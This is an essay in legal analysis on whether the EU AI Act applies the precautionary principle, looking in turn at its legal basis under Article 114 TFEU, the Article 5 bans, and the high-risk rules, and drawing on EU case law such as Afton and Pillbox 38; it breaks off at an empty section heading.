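# Is the EU AI Act a Precautionary Law?

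## What precaution means in EU law, and whether Article 114 leaves room for it

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets the conditions under which companies and public bodies may sell and use AI systems in the EU. The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law, allows public authorities to act against a serious possible harm while the scientific evidence for it is incomplete. Legal scholars disagree about whether the Act is precautionary in this sense, partly because the EU adopted it mainly under its power to build a single market, and the treaty text granting that power does not mention precaution.

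The Act's rules grow stricter as the risk rises. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) divides the European Commission's first draft into four tiers, and the final law keeps them. Article 5 bans a short list of practices whose risk the legislature considers unacceptable. High-risk systems may enter the market only if they meet certain requirements. A system is high-risk if it falls under listed product-safety laws or serves a listed use, such as recruitment. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties. People should know, for instance, that they are talking to a chatbot. For all other systems, the authorities encourage voluntary codes of conduct.

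The final Act also has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into many systems. Providers of the most advanced models have further duties because of "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm specific to these models' high-impact capabilities. The annexes on general-purpose models cover technical documentation, the information providers must give companies building on their models, and the criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk, according to a summary of the law by EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace-safety agency. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The bans took effect in February 2025 and most other rules were due in August 2026, according to KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from a German occupational-safety body. An amending law of July 2026, the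 Digital Omnibus, has since postponed the dates for high-risk systems.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. This definition works best for measured hazards, such as injuries from a type of machine when an insurer knows how often they occur and how severe they are. Under scientific uncertainty, by contrast, a harm is plausible, but nobody can yet determine whether it exists, how far it extends or how probable it is. Ignorance is a further condition, in which nobody has even thought of the harm.

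Precaution is a response to scientific uncertainty. It does not apply to ignorance, because an authority then has no identified risk to act against. Where science has already established a harm and its causes, action against it counts as prevention, which needs no special principle to justify it.

A single law can contain both preventive and precautionary rules. The EU's 2014 directive on tobacco products requires child-proof containers for the nicotine liquid in electronic cigarettes. This rule is preventive because nicotine is a known poison. The directive also restricts advertising for e-cigarettes because vaping may lead people to tobacco. This rule is precautionary because the evidence neither confirmed nor ruled out such a "gateway" effect, according to a World Health Organisation report that the Court of Justice cited in *Pillbox 38 (UK) Ltd v The Secretary of State for Health* (2016).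 Such mixtures complicate the question of whether a whole statute is precautionary. The AI Act is more mixed than most statutes because it has several risk tiers and a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models.

### The Commission's guidelines of 2000

The EU treaties do not define the precautionary principle. The fullest official account is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), a guidance document that does not change the treaties or existing legislation. The Commission distinguished deciding whether to act from deciding how to act. It called the first decision "eminently political" because the answer depends on how much risk a society is willing to accept.

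Three conditions must be met before authorities invoke the precautionary principle. First, someone must have identified a potentially harmful effect of a product, process or phenomenon. Second, scientists must have evaluated that effect as completely as they can, ideally by identifying the hazard, working out how the effect varies with dose, estimating how many people are exposed, and combining these findings to estimate the risk. Third, uncertainty must remain because the data are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise. This uncertainty may come from missing data, a dispute over existing data, or the choice of variables, samples or models. The Commission said that authorities should also consider the views of a credible minority of scientists, so majority support is not required.

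However, authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk that rests on conjecture. The General Court, the EU's lower court, stated this limit in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), while upholding the withdrawal of an antibiotic from animal feed.

Once authorities decide to act, the measure has to satisfy further conditions:

- It must be proportionate to the level of protection that the authorities have chosen, and must not aim at zero risk. A total ban is sometimes excessive and sometimes the only possible response.
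- It must not discriminate between comparable situations.
- It must be consistent with measures in similar areas where the data are complete.
- The authorities must weigh the benefits and costs of acting against those of doing nothing. Public acceptability counts here as well as money, and health outweighs economic interests.
- They must review the measure as science develops.

The Commission added that these conditions apply to all risk management, even when the evidence is complete, so meeting them does not make a law precautionary. The AI Act's "risk-based approach" applies one of them, proportionality, by matching the strictness of the rules to the level of risk. That approach alone therefore does not show whether the Act is precautionary.

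The Commission took a middle position on the burden of proof. EU law requires approval before sale for medicines, pesticides and food additives, and the legislature treats these substances as dangerous until the business has done the scientific work to show otherwise. The EU's 2009 pesticides regulation is a strict example, since the applicant must establish that a product has no harmful effect on health. For most other goods, consumers and their associations must usually demonstrate the danger, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the official summary of the guidelines. A precautionary measure may shift that burden to the producer, but the Commission wanted authorities to decide this case by case and refused to make it a general rule.

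Four questions follow from these guidelines, and they can be put to any rule:

1. Does scientific uncertainty trigger the rule?
2. Does the rule apply before anyone has proved harm?
3. Who must prove safety or danger?
4. Do authorities review the rule as knowledge grows?

The questions do not carry equal weight. The first two are central to precaution, and a rule that fails the first is prevention or something else. Many ordinary safety rules pass the second, such as those requiring lifts to be inspected before they fail. Shifting the burden of proof makes a rule more strongly precautionary but is not essential. Review is on the Commission's general list, but it has a particular role under uncertainty. The restriction stays in place while the data are incomplete and the risk is still too high for society to accept, and regulators can loosen or tighten it in light of new findings. A rule that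 passes the first two questions but fails the fourth is still precautionary, though poorly implemented.

### A worked case: the fuel additive MMT

All four answers are clear in the Court of Justice's *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010). The case concerned MMT, a manganese compound that raises the octane rating of petrol. An EU directive capped it at 6 milligrams of manganese per litre from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. Afton, which makes the additive, argued that no proper risk assessment supported the caps and that they amounted to a ban.

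The judges found real uncertainty about MMT's effects on health, because no public or independent body had assessed them and the industry studies reached widely different conclusions depending on whether carmakers or MMT producers had carried them out. The judges held that the legislature could act without waiting for full proof that the risks were real and serious. The directive's preamble also addressed the burden of proof, allowing a higher limit only if someone could demonstrate that higher doses caused no adverse effects, although the Commission had to develop the test method and report by the end of 2012. The limit was provisional and could be revised in light of that report.

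Afton also complained that the figures had no scientific basis. The Court of Justice answered that as long as the nature of the harm is uncertain, nobody can have the information needed to set the right number. Legislators may therefore lawfully set a somewhat arbitrary threshold, provided that the doubt behind it is genuine and there is a way to revise it.

### The argument from the legal basis

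Every EU law needs a legal basis, a treaty article that gives the EU the power to adopt it. Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) requires environmental policy to be based on the precautionary principle. Article 114 TFEU, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the internal market, does not mention the principle. The AI Act rests on Article 114. It also rests on Article 16, on personal data, but only for its rules on law enforcement use of remote biometric identification, risk assessments of individuals, and systems that sort people by their biometric data. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rests on Article 114 alone. One simple argument is that the Act is not precautionary because the treaties confine precaution to the environment and the Act is a market law.

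Only one treaty article names the precautionary principle, but that is a weak reason to confine the principle to laws based on that article. The European Commission rejected that limit as early as 2000, when it wrote that the principle's scope is "far wider". The Court of Justice had already moved in that direction in 1998, when it ruled on the EU's ban on British beef exports during the BSE crisis. It held that the institutions may protect human health without waiting until the reality and seriousness of a risk become fully apparent. In *Artegodan* (2002), a dispute over slimming drugs, the General Court went further and described precaution as a general principle of EU law, under which authorities must act against potential risks to public health, safety and the environment. As a general principle, it still applies when the legislature uses a different legal basis, such as Article 114.

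Article 114 leaves some room for precaution. Its third paragraph requires the Commission to start from a high level of protection in proposals on health, safety, the environment and consumers, taking account of "any new development based on scientific facts". Parliament and Council must pursue the same objective. The Court of Justice has not read the phrase about scientific facts as a demand for evidence before action, although the wording allows that reading and a company resisting regulation would presumably argue for it. In *Afton*, the Court considered the forerunner of this paragraph alongside the environmental article and upheld the caps under both.

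The MMT case is useful here because the cap was an internal-market measure. It rests on the forerunner of Article 114, and the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/30/EC* (2009) cites the environmental power only for some of its other provisions. A sceptic could still point out that the directive dealt with pollution, and that the judges referred to the environmental article when they explained where precaution came from.

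That reply does not work for *Pillbox 38*, in which a manufacturer challenged the e-cigarette rules as disproportionate, arguing that vaping was largely harmless or even beneficial. The rules are part of a harmonising directive, and the Court of Justice cited no environmental article in its reasoning on precaution. It nonetheless held that the legislature "had to take account of the precautionary principle", which makes doing so a duty rather than just a permission. The Court relied on the same principle to uphold a rule that manufacturers must notify the authorities six months before putting a product on sale. The manufacturer had proposed common technical standards as a milder alternative, but the Court replied that standards require substantial data about a product, which the legislature did not have when it adopted the directive.

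REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, shows that precaution is compatible with Article 114. Parliament and the Council adopted it under that article's predecessor and wrote into the regulation's first article that the precautionary principle underpins its provisions.

### The wording of the AI Act

REACH also gives the sceptics a better argument. It shows that the legislature can write precaution into a market law when it wants to, so its omission elsewhere may be significant. The word "precaution" does not appear in recitals 1 to 16 of the AI Act, which set out the law's purpose, its legal bases and the meaning of its main terms. These recitals refer instead to trustworthy AI, innovation, and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Recital 8 mentions the European Parliament's resolution of 20 October 2020, which asked for AI legislation, but describes it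 as a request for "the protection of ethical principles". The legal scholars Vargas and De Gregorio find that none of the EU's digital laws formally invokes the precautionary principle, although the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models mentions it.

The AI Act's silence about precaution matters less than the comparison with REACH suggests. None of the recitals that the judges quoted in *Pillbox 38* contains the word either, and neither does the recital on MMT in the fuel directive. The Court of Justice still applied the precautionary principle in both cases, because of the state of the evidence and the way the rules responded to it. The MMT recital describes a precautionary measure: the additive "might" harm health, so a limit is necessary "pending further review". By comparison, recital 5 of the AI Act states that AI "may generate risks and cause harm", which is compatible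 with precaution but would also fit a law on well-understood risks.

A more serious difficulty is that all of the rulings above concern health or the environment, while the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law. The courts could extend the principle from the environment to health because the treaty lists the protection of human health among the aims of environmental policy, and the judges in the BSE case relied on that text. The environmental article contains no similar link to non-discrimination or privacy, and it is not obvious what a "scientific evaluation" of a threat to human dignity would involve. *Artegodan* covers safety, so the case law readily applies to an AI system that might injure people. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies these rulings to AI and concludes that the principle would help states justify restrictions on products that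 could cause irreversible damage, an argument that also fits the case law. The courts could extend the principle to harms to rights, but the health cases do not establish that it applies to them.

### What Article 114 takes away

A law under Article 114 must genuinely serve the internal market. In its *Tobacco Advertising* judgment of 2000, the Court of Justice annulled a directive that failed this test. Under the resulting rule, as Marušić explains in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights* (2025), the EU may legislate against obstacles to trade that do not yet exist if they are likely to arise and the measure is designed to prevent them. It may not do so where the real aim is something else, such as public health, and harmonisation is incidental.

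Marušić finds arguments both for and against Article 114 as a sound legal basis for the AI Act. The Act prevents national AI rules from diverging, which supports using Article 114. But it also reaches deep into privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression, which fundamental rights instruments have traditionally covered. The preamble offers little evidence of fragmentation, since recital 3 records only that certain member states "have already explored" national rules. This is probably enough, because, as Marušić notes, a later judgment requires a preamble to describe only the general situation behind the measure. The case commentary *Breaking through the foul and ugly mists of vapours* also describes the Court of Justice as rather lenient on Article 114, except when it annulled the advertising directive.

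This test involves a forecast of what national parliaments are likely to do. The European Parliament and the Council could satisfy it without presenting any evidence, even uncertain evidence, that AI hurts anyone, so the forecast is not a form of precaution, though it could easily be mistaken for one.

The other drawback is that member states can lose the power to take precautions of their own. They have this power where the EU has not harmonised the rules. Sweden, for example, banned the solvent trichloroethylene when researchers could not establish a safe level of exposure, and in *Toolex* (2000) the Court of Justice declined to fault the ban. Harmonisation can remove the power, which lawyers call pre-emption. Under recital 1 of the AI Act, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises it. When the Act was still a draft,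 Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned of significant consequences for national action. A government that fears an AI system would now find it hard to invoke precaution if the EU considers the system safe enough, so the argument of *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* about what states may do has less force inside the EU than outside it.

Member states keep some room for precaution. Recital 9 of the AI Act preserves national laws that pursue other legitimate aims and are not specific to AI, such as labour law and the protection of minors. States may also legislate on matters that an EU law does not regulate, as the Court of Justice accepted for tobacco packaging in *Philip Morris Brands SARL and Others v Secretary of State for Health* (2016). Article 114(5) lets a state introduce stricter rules after harmonisation, but only on the basis of new scientific evidence about the environment or the working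 environment, and only for a problem specific to that state. This is close to the reverse of precaution, because the state must produce the evidence before it can act.

Pre-emption therefore moves the decision to the EU level without determining how cautious it will be. A uniform rule can protect people in countries that would never have passed a ban themselves, but it can also require countries to allow what they would have prohibited.

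Article 114 required the EU to defend the Act as a market measure, but it did not prevent the Act from including precautionary rules. Whether a particular rule is precautionary depends on the evidence behind it, which the legal basis does not reveal. The e-cigarette directive, for example, used the same article for both child-proof caps and advertising limits, although the two rested on different evidence.

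## The banned practices: precaution or a judgment about values?

Article 5 of the AI Act originally listed eight prohibited practices, and two more have applied since 2 December 2026. For most of them, the law forbids placing such a system on the EU market, putting it into service, or using it. For live facial recognition by police in public places, it forbids only the use, with exceptions such as finding missing people. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

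The legislature assessed the risks of these practices itself. The legal scholar García Majado, in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, calls the result an irrebuttable presumption. Parliament and the Council decided in advance that the practices, as Article 5 defines them, are incompatible with fundamental rights, so a company whose system fits the definition cannot argue that its own version is harmless. They justified this in recital 28 by saying that the practices contradict values such as human dignity, equality and democracy, and did not mention uncertainty. But the definitions differ considerably in what they require, so the four questions have to be asked about each ban separately.

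### Manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerability

Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must distort a person's behaviour, or aim to, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm to them or someone else, or be reasonably likely to. García Majado gives the example of a chatbot that gets people to reveal their passwords. Article 5(1)(b) has the same harm threshold but covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty.

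Both bans apply before anyone has proved harm, because likely harm is enough. It is more doubtful whether scientific uncertainty triggers them, because calling a harm "reasonably likely" requires an estimate of its probability, and nobody can yet make that estimate when the science is uncertain. If psychologists disagreed about whether a companion chatbot makes lonely teenagers more isolated, that disagreement could itself justify a restriction under a precautionary rule. Under Article 5(1)(a), an authority would still bear the burden of proving that significant harm was likely.

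The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first yearly review of the bans, is slightly more flexible on causation. An AI-assisted scam falls under these bans only if there is a "plausible causal link" between the system and the victim's financial loss. The loss must still be significant and must have occurred or be reasonably likely.

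The Commission has also brought precaution into these two bans through its 2025 guidelines on Article 5, which cite Article 191(2) TFEU, the environmental article, to explain what counts as significant harm. According to Gulotta (2026), in *The European Normative Response to the Data Society*, this was the Commission's first reference to the precautionary principle in relation to AI. The Commission concluded from Article 191(2) and the Act's aim of a high level of protection that authorities should consider systemic and indirect harms as well as immediate ones. This widens the range of harms that count, but it does not lower the likelihood of harm that an authority must show.

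The guidelines also exclude minor physical harms such as bruises or temporary discomfort. Gulotta objects that this is hard to reconcile with the right to the integrity of the person in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In her view, any physical or psychological harm should count as significant, and only financial harm should need to meet a threshold.

### Social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) bans systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is in an unrelated context or out of proportion to the behaviour. A city that refused someone housing support because of overdue library books would probably break the ban on both grounds. The Commission's first draft covered only public authorities, but the final text also covers companies.

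Unlike the bans on manipulation, the ban on social scoring has no threshold of significant harm. Unfavourable treatment is part of the definition of the banned practice, so researchers do not need to find out whether scoring leads to it. The objection is that treating people this way is unjust, and it would stand even if a study showed that scoring made a population more law-abiding. The legislature predicted some consequences, including discrimination and the exclusion of certain groups, but the ban would still apply to a scoring system that auditors had found free of bias.

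The ban on social scoring therefore fails the first question. It is a judgment about values, which a legislature can make without scientific evidence. The ban applies before anyone proves damage, but that does not make it precautionary, since the rule against opening other people's letters does the same. It also does not shift the burden of proof to the company, because evidence of safety would not exempt the company from the ban.

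### Emotion recognition at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) forbids AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It applies to inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices. According to *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the ban does not cover software that infers mood from written text or systems that check pilots for fatigue, since fatigue is a physical state.

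This ban looks the most scientific of the three. In recital 44, the legislature defends it partly by citing weaknesses in the technology. People express emotions differently across cultures, and the same person expresses them differently at different times, so the systems have limited reliability and their results may not hold in other settings.

These are doubts about whether a tool works, whereas precaution responds to doubts about whether a product causes harm. Convincing evidence that the fuel additive MMT did not damage health would have removed the reason for the cap. Settling the dispute about emotion recognition would not make the practice acceptable to someone who objects to the intrusion. If the software misreads faces, employers who rely on it will judge their staff on false readings, so the finding confirms a harm. If it reads them accurately, employers learn what their staff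 really feel, which makes the intrusion worse. The case for the ban therefore does not depend on the question remaining open.

Doubts about accuracy are still relevant to harm, because errors may fall more heavily on some groups than on others if expressions vary between cultures. It is uncertain how often this happens in real workplaces and with what consequences, and the legislature wrote only that such systems "could lead to detrimental or unfavourable treatment". That part of recital 44 is precautionary, but the rest relies on the intrusiveness of the systems and the power that employers and schools hold over people, which are reasons of principle.

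The exceptions fit an objection to intrusion better than a concern about unreliability. If unreliability were the main concern, it would be odd to allow these systems in medicine, where a wrong reading can do more damage than in a staff meeting. The exceptions make more sense as a judgment that protecting someone's health or safety can justify an intrusion that an employer's curiosity about morale cannot. Weighing interests in this way is part of all risk management, so the exceptions are evidence of proportionality, not precaution.

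García Majado also questions the limits of the ban. A system that is unreliable at work is also unreliable in policing and migration, where the imbalance of power is even greater. Parliament tried to extend the ban to both areas but failed. A border guard may therefore use a type of system that a head teacher may not, subject to the rules for high-risk systems. The scientific doubts cannot explain that difference, which looks more like the result of political bargaining.

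### Does a ban need a scientific evaluation?

Some legal scholars nevertheless think the bans apply the precautionary principle without naming it, and Amodio considers them the only explicitly precautionary measure in the Act. They argue that these practices could damage society and individual rights so gravely that the legislature forbids them before the damage occurs, even without certainty. The argument draws on ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a safety engineering model that sorts risks into intolerable, tolerable once reduced as far as practicable, and broadly acceptable. On this reading, Article 5 covers the intolerable risks, which no safeguard could reduce far enough.

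The argument shows that the bans apply early, but it assumes uncertainty instead of proving it. Engineers also class well-measured risks as intolerable, for example when they know a component fails too often. Placing a practice in the top category shows how bad the legislature thinks it is, but doesn't show how much anyone knows about it.

Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023), in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, cast doubt on the argument on different grounds. They found that empirical knowledge had little influence on the design of the Commission's 2021 draft. The Commission had gathered evidence through public consultations but disregarded it on several important points, including whether AI needed one general law or separate rules for each sector. Instead, the EU's values and the need for consistency with existing EU law shaped the draft. The risks it addressed were threats to human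 rights, which are difficult to quantify, whereas EU health and environmental law usually deals with measurable threats of physical harm.

If they are right, the bans may not meet the Commission's own conditions for invoking precaution, because a legislature that has not evaluated a harm does not know what uncertainty remains.

However, this finding does not settle the matter for each ban. The Commission could have ignored the evidence on whether to regulate by sector and still considered the evidence on whether manipulative software hurts people. The 2021 draft also contained no ban on emotion recognition. Parliament added it by amendment, and the final preamble briefly gives scientific reasons for it.

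One can also reply that, in principle, a plausible threat to a fundamental right can justify early action even if nobody can measure it. Gulotta supports this with EU case law, in which the degree of scientific uncertainty the courts require may vary with the value or right at stake. She adds that leaving people to rely on the Charter in court after the event would not protect them effectively.

The reply works where the effects of a system are in doubt. Researchers can't draw a dose-response curve for the loss of personal autonomy, but they can run experiments on persuasion and collect reports of incidents. That would be a rough evaluation, and it could leave real uncertainty. The reply is less useful for social scoring, because a harm can be certain even if it is impossible to measure. Few people would doubt that having a stranger read one's letters is an indignity, though no instrument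 can measure it. Where the legislature is sure that a practice violates dignity, there is no uncertainty for precaution to address.

### Deepfakes

Gulotta also wants the EU to use precaution more widely. Her example is deepfakes (realistic but false images, video or sound) on platforms that minors use. She argues that their psychological effect on children is still unknown, especially when they are used for bullying or gender-based violence, and that the Act's labelling duties may not be enough. In her view, authorities could therefore stop companies from deploying deepfake tools on those platforms while the evidence is incomplete. She accepts that this might slow innovation.

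The first two questions have clearer answers for her proposal than for any of the three bans above, since it would restrict a product because its effects are uncertain. But she also writes that precaution may mean refraining from a technology until it is scientifically certain to be safe. That goes beyond the Commission's 2000 guidelines, which reject zero risk as an aim. A suspension that regulators had to reconsider as studies came in would be easier to defend.

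The EU did ban some deepfake tools in 2026, though for a different reason. The Digital Omnibus, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added two practices to Article 5: generating realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of identifiable people without their consent, and generating child sexual abuse material. Neither ban was in the Commission's proposal of November 2025. The Council and Parliament both proposed bans on sexual deepfakes in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) attributes the move to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

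These bans responded to harm that was already visible. The preamble classes non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence in itself and describes an urgent need for a ban because "nudification" apps were spreading. It may be uncertain how long the psychological damage lasts, but that uncertainty was not the reason for the bans. They are therefore mainly preventive rather than precautionary.

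They do, however, demand more of providers than the older bans do. A provider breaks the law if its system is intended to produce the material, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the preamble, adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider of an ordinary image generator therefore has good reason to keep evidence that its safeguards work, although the text does not formally reverse the burden of proof.

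AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) had called for a limit of this kind, under which a ban would cover only systems without adequate safeguards. AlgorithmWatch warned that a ban could otherwise overreach, particularly for open-source AI. The final text comes close to that proposal, and the preamble takes open-source release into account when it describes what a provider must do about misuse.

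### The yearly review

Under *Article 112* of the Act, the Commission must assess once a year whether the list of bans needs amending and report to Parliament and the Council. This duty lasts as long as the Commission's power to amend certain other parts of the Act, which runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can use that power to add to the list of high-risk uses, but changing the bans in Article 5 requires new legislation.

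The Digital Omnibus did not change this duty to keep Article 5 under review, though it amended the articles on either side of it, 111 and 113. The European Parliament and Council cited the duty as part of their reason for adding the two bans in 2026.

Article 5 therefore passes the fourth question on paper. The Commission's first review, completed in May 2026, was less precautionary. The Commission looked for "substantial evidence" that the existing bans fail to deal with harmful new practices, and for a gap left by other EU laws. It also went through 3,791 incidents from an OECD database, setting aside the merely hypothetical ones and keeping those in which damage had occurred or had been reasonably likely. Excluding conjecture is consistent with the case law, but a method based on past incidents will tend to miss plausible harms that have not yet led to an incident.

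Emotion recognition shows the effect of this standard. Several respondents to the European Commission's consultation asked for a ban on it in sensitive areas such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need for one, because there was no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people's rights, and it marked the subject for further monitoring. Those rules had not yet begun to apply, so such evidence could hardly have existed. Under a precautionary approach, the lack of evidence alone would not have been a reason to wait.

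The review is also mainly a way to add bans. The Commission's two criteria identify practices that the list should include, and neither covers whether an existing ban is still justified. Unlike the MMT cap, the ban on emotion recognition has no test method or date for reconsideration, even though the legislature defended it partly on scientific grounds that new research could overturn.

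## The high-risk rules: precaution or ordinary risk management?

Most of the Act's detailed obligations concern high-risk systems. Suppose a software company sells a program that reads job applications, scores each applicant and shows the employer the twenty best. The Act calls the company the "provider" and the employer the "deployer".

### Listing and exemption

AI in a product covered by safety law is high-risk only if the product already needs an outside safety check, as many medical devices do. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, law enforcement and employment. The employment entry includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the scoring program is high-risk even if nobody has shown that it has harmed an applicant.

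Providers of listed systems can claim an exemption. The 2026 amendments left its conditions in Article 6(3) unchanged, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The exemption is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies to a system that does one of the following:

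- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human assessment
- prepares the ground for an assessment.

A tool that converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify for the exemption from high-risk classification. The provider decides this itself, but it must document its reasons before sale, register the system in an EU database and give the documentation to a national authority on request.

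The scoring program cannot qualify, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for instance by predicting their performance at work. The provider would keep its duties even if an audit found no bias. García Majado found the same kind of irrebuttable presumption in the bans, although here it leads to obligations rather than a prohibition.

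The Commission can change the four conditions, but it needs "concrete and reliable evidence" both to add an exemption and to remove one. Requiring such evidence before loosening a rule fits a precautionary approach, but requiring it before tightening one does not, because an exemption would stay in place despite a plausible but unproven danger.

### Managing risk until it is "acceptable"

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the program's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. One obvious risk is that the program gives women lower scores because it learned from past hiring decisions that favoured men. A foreseeable misuse would be an employer rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their applications.

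The provider must also test the program before sale against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance. For example, it might require that equally qualified women reach the shortlist at least 95% as often as men. The Act contains no such figure. Article 9 requires only that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who judges this or how much risk is acceptable, so in practice the provider decides first.

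The provider also chooses how to treat missing data. Suppose it tests the program on 20 disabled applicants and finds no wrongful rejections. It could report an error rate of zero, or it could more cautiously report that the true rate may be as high as about 14%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. With 2,000 applicants and no errors, that limit would fall to about 0.15%. Article 9 does not settle which estimate to use. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation of risk suits them. A company that treats errors it has never observed as impossible has a reason to collect less data. If the Act required the cautious estimate, gaps in the data would count against the provider, much as they count against a pesticide maker that must prove its product safe.

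### Conformity assessment and monitoring after sale

Before selling the program, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements, then sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. No one outside the company has to accept this proof before recruitment software goes on sale. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, according to the preamble to the European Union's amending regulation.

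A national authority can later make a reasoned request, and the provider must then demonstrate that the program complies. If the program meets official technical standards to which the EU has published references, it is presumed to comply, which makes the authority's task harder.

After selling the program, the provider must collect and review information about how it works in use, update its risk assessment and correct problems. It must also report serious incidents, including breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. An authority can order measures against a program that meets every requirement but still presents a risk, but it has to establish that risk. This may be difficult in recruitment, because rejected applicants seldom learn why they failed or how the program scored other people.

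### What is precautionary about these duties

The duties before sale are precautionary only if scientific uncertainty triggers them. They look precautionary because they apply before anyone has suffered harm and the provider has to produce the evidence, but those features alone are not enough, just as they are not enough to make lift inspections precautionary.

For a program that scores job applicants, the high-risk rules are mostly ordinary risk management. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus describes bias, poor accuracy and unpredictable behaviour as risks "inherent to AI systems", so the legislature treats them as known types of hazard. Nobody knows in advance how serious they will be in a particular program, but testing is the usual way to find out, as it is for a new lift. Some wider effects are more uncertain, such as what happens to people when every large employer uses the same software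 and it rejects them each time. Article 9 may not cover these effects, because it applies only to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

Self-assessment also weakens the shift in the burden of proof, because the provider only has to convince itself before sale.

The word "acceptable" is less of a problem in itself, since the Commission's 2000 guidelines did not aim at zero risk either. But the guidelines left public authorities to decide what level of risk was acceptable, while Article 9 leaves much of that decision to the company selling the product. Overall, the duties are ordinary risk management with some precautionary features. The clearest of these is that the provider of a listed system must justify any exemption.

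### Adding new uses to the list

Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III only if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk equivalent to or greater than that of systems already on the list.

The second condition is difficult to meet under scientific uncertainty, because the Commission cannot easily compare a risk that nobody can estimate with one already listed. The criteria for applying it are less demanding. The Commission must consider both past harm and "significant concerns" about the likelihood of harm, and documented allegations can serve as evidence. It must also consider whether people can avoid the system's decisions and whether the effects are reversible. The Commission could therefore list a worrying new way of monitoring employees before researchers had measured its effects, but it probably could not list a worrying new companion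 chatbot for adults, however strong the evidence, because the chatbot would fall outside the eight areas.

The Commission can remove a use from the high-risk list only if it finds that the use no longer poses any significant risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. A use therefore stays listed while its safety is in doubt, so the removal rule is closer to precaution than the rule for adding uses.

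### Has EU digital law left precaution behind?

Vargas and De Gregorio (2026) argue in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* that EU digital law has moved away from precaution in three ways. They draw on the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. The AI Act's high-risk rules are a good test of their argument.

The first change is who assesses risk. Pharmaceutical companies run trials and supply the data, but a public agency decides whether a medicine can go on sale. Digital companies largely assess their own risks, partly because they control the data and understand their systems better than regulators do. Self-assessment describes the scoring program well once it is on the high-risk list, but describes the listing itself less well, because Parliament and the Council decided that recruitment was high-risk and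 gave providers of profiling systems no way to disagree.

The second change is that constitutional values, such as equality and privacy, take the place of scientific measurement, though only partly in the case of recruitment. Regulators can measure a pollutant in micrograms per cubic metre, but algorithmic bias has no comparable stable unit. The provider of a recruitment system can still count how many women and men reach the shortlist, and Article 9 requires it to test the system against metrics. But science can't determine which differences are unfair or how large a difference an employer may accept, so people must use values to decide what to do with the results.

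The third change is from prohibition to mitigation. Under precautionary laws, regulators respond to uncertainty with stricter measures, such as emission limits or product bans. Under digital laws, companies usually keep their products on the market and adjust them as problems appear. This contrast is the weakest of the three, because precaution does not require a ban. Vargas and De Gregorio describe environmental impact assessments as a precautionary tool, although the law on them does not require any particular outcome. The more important difference is that a public authority considers an environmental assessment before it approves a project, while the provider of the scoring program needs no approval.

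They also concede that the AI Act has precautionary elements, namely the bans and the technical threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their argument is therefore about the general direction of digital law and allows exceptions. For the high-risk rules, their point about who decides is the most convincing.

### Two critics with opposite remedies

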